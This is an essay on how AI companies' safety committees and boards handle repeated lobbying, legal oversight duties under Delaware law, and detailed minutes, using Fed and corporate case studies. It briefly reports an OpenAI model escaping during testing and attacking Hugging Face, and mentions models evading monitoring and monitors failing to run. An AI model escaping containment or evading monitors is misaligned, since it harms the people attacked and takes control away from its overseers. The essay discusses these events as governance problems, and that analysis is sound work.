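In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the people who apply repeated pressure. They considered employees who have useful information and also gain or lose from a decision. These employees spend effort trying to sway the decision-maker, which Milgrom and Roberts called influence activities. They may do this without lying, by preparing a case when they could be doing their jobs and choosing the facts that help it.

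A decision-maker who knows that employees are lobbying can discount what they say, but employees may still lobby because staying silent while everyone else lobbies can make it look as if they have no case. This takes effort away from the company's other work and can lead to bad decisions.

Suppose ten teams want the same computing time, and each spends five days making its case to a committee. The teams spend 50 days in total, but what the committee learns improves its decision by the equivalent of only 30 days' work. The company would be 20 days better off if the committee refused to hear the teams and used a fixed rule, even though the rule would sometimes choose the wrong team.

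Milgrom and Roberts argued that a company can gain by limiting access to decision-makers or by limiting their discretion. Employees who know in advance that no argument will change the answer have less reason to prepare one. A danger threshold in a safety framework works the same way if the company sets it before testing. By the same reasoning, when Anthropic replaced a fixed commitment to pause with a judgment about risks, benefits and competitors, it gave people inside the company more to argue about.

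In a safety decision, refusing to hear anyone can lose the committee more than it saves. The lost information in the example was worth 30 days' work, but the committee could also miss a warning that a model can evade its monitoring, which might be worth far more than all the time staff spend on lobbying. The theory also fits employees who lobby their boss better than it fits a chief executive who lobbies directors, since a board can hardly refuse to hear the person it has to supervise.

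It makes more sense to limit requests for a different answer than to limit reports of danger. Managers would have an incentive to present such requests as reports of danger, for instance by describing a competitor's imminent launch as a safety reason to move faster. A committee could hear such a report at once without reopening the launch decision.

### Five hearings for one request

Repeated requests make a wrong approval more likely, because managers can try again after a refusal, whereas an approval usually ends the matter. Suppose a committee wrongly approves 10% of the launches it ought to refuse. If managers can bring such a request back unchanged, the committee has to refuse it every time to stop the launch. Over five independent hearings, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

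A committee that refused a request on Monday will probably refuse it again on Wednesday, because the same members read much the same evidence. The hearings are therefore not really independent. If the members always reached the same view of the same paper, the risk would be 10% whether they held one hearing or five.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose half of the 10% comes from papers so misleading that the committee approves at the first hearing, and half from chance, such as a careful member being absent. In 95 cases out of 100, the paper is accurate enough for the committee to refuse, but at each hearing there is still about a 5.3% (5/95) chance that it approves by mistake. After five hearings, the chance of a wrong approval is 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.947⁵), or about 28%.

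Fatigue has the opposite effect, raising the chance of error. Members may grow tired of the argument, dislike always being the ones who say no, or assume that a request which keeps coming back must have some merit. If the chance of error is 10% at the first hearing and rises by five percentage points at each later one, the chance of at least one error over five hearings is 68%.

| Number of hearings | Independent hearings | Half the initial error comes from the paper | Members tire |
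|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 24% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 68% |

These error rates are invented, and nobody outside the AI companies knows the real ones. Members who vote in turn may copy each other, which changes the chance of error at each hearing. But extra hearings can only add to the chance of a wrong approval, unless the first answer completely determines the later ones.

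A committee can protect itself from repeated pressure with a rule that a refused request may return only with new evidence. Managers would have to state what had changed, and the chair could turn away a paper that only rearranged the old arguments. If each hearing had an independent 10% chance of approving the request, five hearings would give a 41% chance of at least one approval. If only one of the four return requests contained new evidence, the committee would hold two hearings, and the chance would fall to 19%. New evidence is also a better reason than tiredness for members to change their minds. For example, if engineers have built a filter that blocks the attacks that led to the refusal, the committee should look again.

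"New evidence" needs a careful definition, because managers can produce it by repeating a test until they like the result. Suppose the invented company with a danger threshold of 60 successful attacks out of 100 has a model that would really succeed in 65% of attacks. A test of 100 randomly chosen attacks has about a 12% chance of scoring below 60. If the company runs five such tests and shows the committee only the lowest score, the chance of a misleading pass rises to about 49%.

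The committee can avoid this by asking for every result and combining them. Across all 500 attacks, the same model has less than a 1% chance of scoring below 60%. The extra tests then make the directors' decision more accurate instead of misleading them, so the rule should require managers to attach every test they ran since the last refusal, including the ones that went badly.

### When the persistent person is right

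Safety staff may need persistence more than managers do. An engineer with a valid objection may be alone, junior and facing a launch deadline. If each independent hearing has a 10% chance of persuading the committee, five hearings give the objection the same 41% chance of success. A rule against all repetition would protect the committee from the manager's pressure, but it would also prevent the engineer from raising a valid objection again.

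Stasser and Titus's results suggest that it is hard for a lone member to persuade a group. Seven of the groups with divided information chose the best candidate, and in all seven at least two members had favoured that candidate from the start. An objector may therefore do better to convince one colleague before the meeting than to repeat the objection during it. That is also informal deliberation, so it would be unfair to condemn it only when managers do it. The fairest safeguard is for both sides to tell the full committee afterwards what they discussed.

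There is still a case for treating the two kinds of request differently. A committee that wrongly delays a model loses the company time and money but can approve the release later, while the harm from wrongly approving one may be permanent, especially once outsiders have copied the weights. Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of being correct, and the committee would act on it if it were correct. Hearing it again is worthwhile if the harm it could prevent is more than 20 times the cost of the hearing. The harms in the companies' safety frameworks easily meet that condition.

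Letting an objector reopen an approval forever would be harder to defend. If every launch could go back to the committee until somebody voted against it, each new hearing would add another chance of refusal, and safe models would be blocked. Directors might also stop taking the objector seriously. A reasonable compromise would let an objector repeat a warning once without new evidence, to a different audience such as the board committee. After that, the objector would have to say what had changed or which test would settle the matter.

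### AI systems as persuaders

People pressing a committee may soon have more help from AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026, revised November) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems changed people's stated attitudes by 6 percentage points more than champion debaters did, and by about 6 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

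The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of what they wrote. Their messages averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

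This does not show that AI can out-argue a committee, because the participants were online volunteers who talked one-to-one with a stranger and did not have to defend a decision to colleagues afterwards. Directors can question the person behind a request, compare notes and send someone to check the figures. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured the effect of single conversations, so their results do not show whether a tenth message on the same subject would persuade the reader further or only irritate them.

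The result is more relevant to a director who reads alone. Managers could use AI to answer every objection at length within minutes of a refusal, and a part-time director would have little chance of checking 37 claims before the next meeting. Limiting the length of board papers might help, judging by what happened when the researchers slowed the AI down, although they did not test this on a board. A worried engineer could use the same tools to turn a vague concern into a clear case.

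When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their views again after a median of ten months, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A committee may vote on a release the same afternoon, so this drop is less reassuring than it would be for an opinion that people can revise later.

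## What does company law expect directors to do and to record?

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks in their company and to respond when they hear of them. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that established it. Directors can be personally liable if, in bad faith, they set up no system for reporting such risks, or set one up and ignore its warnings. They are not liable merely because a product did harm or they made a poor decision. The duty does not specify what minutes must contain, but if they don't mention a serious risk, a judge deciding whether a lawsuit can continue may infer that the directors never discussed it.

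About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware, according to Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also incorporated there. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors' duties.

### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

Caremark was a healthcare company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and the two sides settled. Chancellor William Allen, the judge who had to approve the settlement, created a new duty when he wrote that directors must try to make sure their company has an adequate reporting system. He also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult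 theory in corporation law" to win on. The settlement gave the shareholders no money, and no director had to pay damages.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach their duty if they "utterly" fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. It found neither failure at AmSouth, which had compliance staff, training and regular reports to the board. The employees' failure to use the system properly did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

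The court also classified the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. A clause in a Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness but, as Meson explains, not for disloyalty. Insurance may still cover damages for disloyalty.

People injured by a product cannot use this duty to claim compensation. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. They must normally ask the board to sue first, unless they can show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Many oversight claims fail at this stage, before anyone has testified.

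### Ice cream and listeria

Blue Bell Creameries recalled all its ice cream in 2015 and laid off more than a third of its workforce after a listeria outbreak killed three customers, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Jack Marchand, a shareholder, used company records to argue that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* explains.

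Blue Bell's managers had received test reports of listeria in some of the company's plants. According to the court, the board's minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of these reports (quoted in Skadden, 2019). Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety and did not require managers to report on it to the directors. The directors had received some favorable information about food safety, but not the reports that were much less favorable.

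Blue Bell followed government rules, had sanitation manuals and paid outsiders to test and audit its plants, and its managers briefed the board on operations. The directors pointed to these measures and argued that Marchand was complaining only that the system had worked badly, which is not enough to hold directors liable under *Stone*. The lower court agreed and dismissed the case, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019).

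The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The manuals and audits helped managers run the plants, but did not ensure that the directors heard about problems. Managers decided whether a briefing on operations would cover food safety. According to a case note on JD Supra, the court wrote that the Caremark duty "would be a chimera" if this arrangement were enough for a risk so central to the company.

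The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it had to assume that Marchand's factual allegations were true and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. It did not find that the directors had broken their duty. Minutes that don't mention the tests may mean that the directors never discussed them, or that they did and the person drafting the minutes left the discussion out. The directors could have testified about this at a trial, but the case later settled, reportedly for $60 million, so no court decided which was true.

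### What Boeing's records did not contain

Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed shareholders to continue their oversight claim against the directors. As at Blue Bell, no board committee was responsible for safety, and safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Managers sometimes mentioned safety when they briefed the board, but no rule required them to.

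The shareholders also alleged that the board had ignored a warning, which the Blue Bell shareholders had not needed to prove. They said the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem and did not investigate whether the aircraft was safe. A senior director had told journalists that the board met very quickly after that crash, but Zurn read the records as contradicting him. If an AI company's directors say publicly that they examined a model closely, a court could likewise compare that claim with their minutes.

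Boeing gave the shareholders tens of thousands of documents before they filed their complaint. It had a strong incentive to include any record that would help its directors, so Zurn inferred that any records of safety discussions missing from those documents had never existed. This inference is stronger than one based on a few pages of minutes, though whoever drafted the minutes could still have left out a real discussion. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid.

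Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* lists later claims that succeeded at an early stage, over drug regulation and over financial reporting at an auto parts company. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers, the senior managers below the board, also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. The case concerned a McDonald's executive accused of ignoring sexual harassment. The judge later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings. By the judge's reasoning about officers, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's head of safety systems could be liable for deliberately keeping a serious warning from the board.

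### How shareholders obtain minutes

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders in public and private companies inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. They need a credible basis for the suspicion but don't have to prove it first. Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes how KT4 Partners used this right to investigate Palantir, a software company that was then private. The court ruled in 2019 that KT4 could have emails because Palantir had conducted some of the relevant business by email. It added that a company that keeps proper formal records can usually meet an inspection request with those alone.

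Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now obtain board and committee minutes, records of those bodies' decisions, and papers directors received in connection with those decisions. They can also obtain basic documents such as the charter, recent annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable precision, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

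If a company has no minutes of a meeting, the court can order it to hand over their "functional equivalent". For example, if directors approved a model launch in a group chat, the chat might qualify. To get any other record, a shareholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

| Record at an AI company | Before the 2025 amendment | Since the amendment |
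|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the safety committee | Available | Available |
| Test report that directors read before a vote | Usually available | Available |
| Risk report sent to directors for information only | Often available | Uncertain, because the law covers papers connected with board decisions |
| Directors' emails and texts | Available if formal records were inadequate | Available as a substitute for missing minutes, or if the shareholder meets the stricter test |
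| Engineers' warning that never reached the board | Sometimes available | Available only if the shareholder meets the stricter test |

The third row affects whether shareholders can see Anthropic's Risk Reports. If the board takes no decision on a report, Anthropic could argue that shareholders have no right to see it. That argument would be much weaker in cases of marginal risk, where the board has to approve the report.

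The amendment made bland minutes safer for a company than missing ones. A sentence recording that the committee "discussed safety and approved the launch" counts as minutes, so a shareholder would have trouble obtaining the emails behind it. But such a sentence gives the directors little evidence of what they considered. Supporters of the amendment can fairly say that companies were spending too much time and money searching private messages for shareholders who had proved nothing. Shareholders can still demand emails and question witnesses under the ordinary rules of evidence if their lawsuit survives the motion to dismiss, but surviving it is difficult without that evidence.

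### Is model safety "mission critical"?

The court in *Marchand* emphasised that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell. *What Is Oversight?* (2019), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, points out that the company made only ice cream. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise depend on AI models for most of their business, and both have published policies that address how those models could cause mass deaths. Their directors could hardly claim that model safety was a minor operational matter. The argument is less certain for a company such as Microsoft, which sells many other products, though a dangerous model could still be central to its legal obligations.

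By May 2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, and there is no known ruling since then. Meson argues that the oversight duty applies as soon as a company decides to build or use AI. This is reasonable if it means that directors should ask about the risks at that point, but they would still be liable only if they acted in bad faith.

It is less clear whether the duty covers risks that don't involve breaking the law. Richards, Layton & Finger describe it as covering "legal and business risks", but judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks alone. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company. But the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke the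 law, and he doubted that the duty extended to business risks of this kind.

The SolarWinds board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, which had not reported to the full board on it for about two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith and dismissed the case, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. An oversight claim might therefore also fail at an AI company whose safety committee rarely reported to the board, especially if the harm caused by its model involved no breach of the law.

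New AI laws weaken that defence. If a law requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, ignoring the framework becomes a legal violation as well as a business risk. Older laws could also weaken the defence. California alleges that OpenAI broke state law in connection with the attack on Hugging Face, and if a court agrees, directors would find it harder to describe the attack as only a business problem.

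### How the test might apply to OpenAI

A shareholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the Hugging Face attack would struggle to show that they had no reporting system, because OpenAI, unlike Blue Bell, had a board committee for safety, the SSC. The shareholder could argue that the system covered releases but not escapes during testing, and that managers could decide whether to tell the committee about one. Those gaps resemble what the court criticised in *Marchand*, but a judge could also treat them as flaws in a real system, as in *Stone*.

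To show that the directors ignored a warning, the shareholder would need evidence that they had received one. No such evidence is public, although staff had noticed suspicious activity two weeks before the attack. The directors now know about the attack, so if a similar escape happened and the minutes recorded no serious discussion of the first escape, a claim would look more like the one against Boeing's directors after the first crash.

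A warning can also concern the monitoring system. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Pierluigi Matera argues that directors should treat signs of a malfunctioning monitor as a red flag, for example when it raises suspiciously few alerts or misses problems that outsiders have noticed. Matera writes mainly about companies that use AI to check their own compliance, but the argument fits AI developers well. By this reasoning, OpenAI's directors would have needed to respond to a report that its monitors had not run on some hacking tests, even if no model had escaped. But Matera also says that directors cannot consciously ignore a signal that never reached them.

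OpenAI's structure could make the evidence hard to obtain. The SSC belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, while investors own shares in OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls. Section 220 lets shareholders inspect their own company's records and, in some cases, a subsidiary's, but generally not a parent's. An investor in OpenAI Group might therefore have no right to the SSC's minutes unless OpenAI Group's board had received them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have powers over the Foundation, so they are better placed to find out what its directors knew.

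### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. This gives them more legal room to delay a profitable model for safety reasons. They still have the ordinary duty of oversight, so a public purpose does not excuse them from finding out what the models can do.

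The public has no right to enforce this balance. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a decision that some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Shareholders can challenge the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would be worth $10 billion. This threshold probably does not apply to an oversight claim, which depends on the directors' loyalty rather than on how they weighed competing interests.

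OpenAI Group's directors have less freedom to balance these interests, because the agreements with the attorneys general bar them from weighing shareholders' returns against safety.

### Does the duty improve oversight or only the paperwork?

The best argument for the duty is that it makes it risky for directors to stay uninformed. If they know that a court may ask how they learned about a central danger, they have a reason to put it on the agenda, assign it to a committee and require managers to report bad news. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (2022) adds that directors who create a reasonable system and monitor it in good faith have legal protection. They don't have to predict every failure. This matters for AI because even the engineers may not know what a new model can do.

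Critics can reply that the same protection rewards paperwork. A board could set up a committee, receive slides every quarter and keep minutes that mention safety each time, without asking a difficult question. A shareholder would then find it hard to prove that the directors "utterly" failed to create a system. Some legal advice adds to this concern. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), lawyers wrote that, for litigation purposes, documenting oversight in case shareholders request records was perhaps even more important than the ruling's reminder to monitor safety.

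There is little evidence that the duty itself makes products safer. Boeing created a board committee for aircraft safety in 2019, but it was already under enormous pressure from the crashes, and the ruling came two years later. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) did not present *Marchand* as a major change in the law. Most claims end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely hear directors explain what they knew. An oversight case against Meta's directors over users' privacy reached trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day.

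The duty probably does more to get information to directors than to improve their decisions. At the invented company whose model completed 57 test attacks against a limit of 60, directors who saw the score, discussed its uncertainty and approved the launch would probably win any later oversight case, even if the model caused a disaster. They would be more likely to lose if they never saw the score because the company had no rule requiring anyone to show it to them.

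## Do detailed minutes improve decisions or suppress dissent?

Detailed minutes can both improve decisions and suppress dissent. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where members of the committee that sets interest rates learned in 1993 that the public would eventually read everything they said. Afterwards they seem to have prepared more and challenged each other less. No known study has tested this at an AI company. The evidence supports minutes that record in detail what directors saw, decided and disagreed about, without recording who said each sentence.

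### What real board minutes show

Companies rarely let researchers read their minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied an exception, eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. According to an earlier version of the study (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), the sample covers 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with one year of minutes from each company between 2007 and 2009. The minutes ran to 4,758 pages and recorded what each person said.

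The directors disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, in only 2.5% of their decisions. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed. On another 8.1% they took the initiative, for example by reviewing who was entitled to a company car and writing a new policy. Each meeting covered several issues, and the directors did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, so the boards were less passive than the low percentages make them look.

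Managers gave the directors more than one option in only 1% of cases. An AI company's directors would be in the same position if managers asked them to approve or reject a full launch without mentioning a release to a few customers. Minutes that list the options would at least show that nobody had offered a limited release.

Votes revealed little about what directors thought. Only 3.3% were not unanimous, but the minutes showed that directors often disagreed before they voted, and many of those in the minority then voted with the majority. At two of the companies, the board wanted large cuts to the chief executive's budget. One board made its chief executive prepare a new budget. The other chief executive said he regarded the demand as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his original figures, so its vote gave no sign that the directors had wanted cuts.

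Even full minutes cannot include information that directors never received. One chief executive stopped giving the board figures on the company's operations after those figures became very poor. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach supplemented the minutes in that case with short interviews with directors. The minutes also left out conversations between meetings, unless someone mentioned them at a meeting.

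These companies differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in that ministers appointed the directors, most directors earned only $185 to $350 per meeting, and none of the companies was deciding whether to release a dangerous technology. The study also had no comparison group with shorter minutes, so it cannot show whether detailed minutes made directors more careful or more reluctant to vote against the chief executive.

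### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The Fed's rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, has 19 members, of whom 12 vote at any one time. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. Staff recorded over the tapes, but only after typing out nearly everything, and they kept a copy of the transcripts. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

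Alan Greenspan, the committee's chair, had warned Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if the public could read them, and that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The old transcripts survived, so researchers could test his prediction by comparing what members said before and after they learned that their discussions were not private.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan. He opened each discussion of interest rates with a proposal, the others gave their views, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage coded what each member said between 1989 and 1997 and compared it with that member's vote, as they explain in a summary of the work, *The cost of central bank transparency*. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree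 with Greenspan aloud, even allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

Their votes did not change. This supports the explanation that publicity made them more cautious, because the Fed published votes both before and after 1993 and only the discussion became newly public. Anyone who looked only at the votes would have missed the effect. Votes at the Fed still hide much of the disagreement. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that members often come to meetings with very different views and may propose three or more policies at a single meeting, although formal dissents are rare.

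In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat asked whether publicity also had benefits. They used software to measure how much members spoke, which subjects they covered and how many numbers they used in the four years before and after the change. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare over several weeks, from the less scripted discussion of interest-rate policy.

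In the policy discussion, members spoke about 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 45% more numbers. Members were giving longer speeches, with less back-and-forth. Some of this could be due to changes in the economy or to the Fed's light editing of the transcripts, which began after 1993 and may have removed some short interruptions.

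Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members had more to gain or lose from what outsiders thought of them, so publicity should have affected them more. The table shows how newer members' behaviour changed compared with that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the committee's average before the change.

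| What the researchers measured | Relative change among newer members |
|---|---|
| Numbers used when discussing the economy | +48% |
| Time spent on data when discussing the economy | +24% |
| Statements when discussing policy | −34% |
| Questions when discussing policy | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | +3.5% |

Newer members also covered a wider range of subjects when discussing the economy, which suggests that they had done more research. They covered a narrower range when discussing policy. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a false starting date in 1990, they found almost no such differences.

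The evidence that newer members dissented less is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. The difference in dissent between newer and older members was not statistically significant when the researchers sorted the discussions into 70 topics instead of 40, or when they used Meade and Stasavage's own measure of disagreement.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. They based this on newer members becoming more influential, meaning that the subjects they raised were more likely to come up later in what Greenspan and others said. This is a reasonable measure of whether colleagues found them worth listening to, but not of whether the committee made better decisions, and the researchers do not claim that it did.

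For a committee deciding on an AI model, I would be wrong to treat the two effects as interchangeable, so their separate value matters.

Managers will supply plenty of numbers in any case, but a director's unplanned question, such as whether the testers used the best available tools, may be harder to replace.

The Bank of England tries to keep both benefits. Its rate-setting committee has tended to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. An AI company's committee could likewise debate freely with no record of who said what, and then have each member state their decision and reasons for the minutes.

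### The rule for medical research boards

US law already requires a record that falls between a transcript and a bare resolution. Ethics boards review medical research on people before it starts, and a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, 21 CFR 56.115, specifies what their minutes must show:

- who attended
- what the board did
- how many members voted for, against and abstained
- the basis for rejecting a study or requiring changes to it
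- a written summary of disputed issues and how the board resolved them

The boards must also keep copies of the proposals they reviewed and let FDA staff inspect their records.

Most of this would suit an AI company. The attendance record shows whether the committee had a quorum. The rule requires the number of votes on each side but not names, so a member can dissent without becoming a target outside the committee. The summary of disputed issues preserves an objection even if the person who raised it later votes with the majority, as many of the Israeli directors did. If the company keeps the papers, an auditor can check what information the directors had.

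The rule requires reasons when a board rejects a study or asks for changes, but not when it approves one. At an AI company, the minutes should give reasons for approvals as well, because a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a mistaken delay. They should also identify the exact version of the model, since engineers may keep changing it after the tests.

The rule sets a minimum for what the minutes must record, but it does not show that ethics boards make good decisions. It depends on an outside agency that can read the minutes. A company that copied the wording without giving any outsider access would lose much of the benefit.

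### Two records of the same meeting

Take the invented company whose model completed 57 test attacks against a limit of 60, ten days before its planned launch. Its five-member board committee could meet, argue for two hours and produce these minutes:

> The committee considered the proposed launch. Management presented the results of safety testing and a discussion followed. The committee noted that the model was below the threshold in the safety framework and approved its release.

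Every sentence could be true, but a reader cannot even tell who attended. A more useful record of a similar meeting might read:

> All five members attended the meeting of 4 March, and none declared a conflict of interest. Two members reported that the chief executive had telephoned them on 2 March about the launch. The committee considered general release on 14 March, release to 20 customers, and a delay for more tests. Members had received the full test report on 1 March, and the head of testing confirmed that it included every test run. Version 4.2 completed 57 of 100 attacks (95% range 47% to 67%), and the threshold is 60. One member argued that the model might be above the threshold and that the testers had used weaker tools than a skilled attacker would. The head of testing agreed about the tools. Management replied that the company had set the threshold before the test and that a competitor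 already sold a similar model. The committee voted three to one, with one abstention, to release the model to 20 customers on 14 March, because the company can monitor them and withdraw access. General release requires a new decision. As conditions of the release, the head of testing will run 400 more attacks with better tools by 28 March, and the head of security will check the customers' use daily and report to the committee by 21 March. The company will suspend access and recall the committee within 24 hours if the model completes 240 of the 400 attacks, or if a customer uses it against a real system without permission.

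This record fits on about a page. It contains no quotations and does not name the objector, although the other members will know who it was. An auditor could check on 29 March whether the head of testing had run the 400 attacks. The larger test would also have a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way, compared with 10 for the first.

The entries on conditions and reopening make later pressure easier to resist. If managers asked for a general release a week later, the chair could request the new test results. Without those entries, each side might remember the terms of the compromise differently.

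A format like this could also improve the decision before anyone votes. Managers who know that the minutes will list every test they ran have a reason to present them all, and a director who has to explain an objection has a reason to read the report. This would be the same effect that Hansen and colleagues found in the Fed's prepared discussions, though no known study has tested it with minutes of this kind.

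### Objections to keeping detailed minutes

Lawyers may worry that the second record would help someone sue the company, because it shows that a director warned of a danger and the majority went ahead. In a shareholder lawsuit, however, the record may protect the directors by showing that they discussed the risk. The worry is stronger if people harmed by the model sue, because they could use the warning to argue that the company knew of the danger. A company alarmed by this could leave the warning out of the minutes, but only acting on the warning would make anyone safer.

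Security is a better reason to leave details out of the minutes, because an explanation of how to get round a safeguard would help an attacker. But the committee can put that material in a separate report with tighter access and record only the report's title, date and conclusion in the minutes. A later reader with permission could still read exactly what the directors saw.

It is harder to stop people from moving the real discussion elsewhere. Economists have argued that experts who must publish their debates will meet privately first and present a united front in public, and they found some suggestive evidence of this at the Fed. A former Fed governor recalled that Greenspan would visit the governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably do not explain the change after 1993, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects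 when they studied only the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities.

A company cannot ban these conversations and would lose useful warnings if it tried. It can ask members to tell the committee about any contact about the decision, as in the example. Some will leave things out, but a chief executive who had telephoned three of the five directors could hide the calls only if all three kept quiet.

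Whoever drafts the minutes may also write them to protect the company. A drafter who reports to the chief executive may turn "the test used weak tools" into "members discussed the testing method". The committee can reduce this risk by having its secretary read out the decision, vote and conditions before the meeting ends, and by letting objectors approve the wording of their objections. Directors can also use the minutes to protect themselves. In some economic models, experts who are confident in their own ability exaggerate their differences when outsiders are watching, to look more impressive. Asking each objector what evidence would change their mind would make it easier to spot objections raised only for the record.

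### Sealed records, delayed publication and signed dissents

A company can keep detailed records without publishing them at once. The main alternatives protect different things.

| Method | Who reads the record | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed record | Directors, and an auditor or regulator under agreed conditions | Protects secrets while preserving evidence | The company may control when anyone opens it |
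| Delayed publication | Everyone, after a fixed period | Lets outsiders judge the committee's work | May come too late to correct a mistake |
| Signed dissent | The board, and possibly the public | Preserves the objector's own words | Exposes the objector to pressure |

Delaying publication does not remove the effect on what people say. The Fed's members changed their behaviour even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. With the same delay, an AI company could release and replace several generations of models before anyone outside learned why its committee had approved the first.

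Signed dissents would probably be rare, judging by the Israeli boards and the Fed, so a company that relied on them would miss most disagreements. They are still worth allowing, because a director who thinks the minutes have softened an important warning can set it out in full, and the others must then decide whether to answer it. But a director whose seat depends on a founder may prefer the unsigned summary.

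A sealed record seems the best starting point for release decisions, provided someone other than the managers can open it. The company could give its external auditor access to all the minutes and agree in advance to let a regulator read the relevant ones after a serious incident. It could also publish the number of approvals, refusals and delays each year without revealing who said what. A court might still order the company to produce the sealed record.

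### Recordings and AI-drafted minutes

Software can now transcribe a meeting and draft the minutes moments after it ends. This saves work and may catch a condition or objection that a secretary missed. It also creates a verbatim record by default, which is much closer to the Fed's transcripts than to a one-page summary. Directors who know that the software records every word may ask fewer questions, even if the company never intends to publish the transcript.

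Lawyers advising boards in 2025 and 2026 were generally cautious about these tools. They usually worried that a transcript could become evidence in a lawsuit, that an outside supplier might store confidential material, and that recording a lawyer's advice could weaken the company's right to keep it private. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

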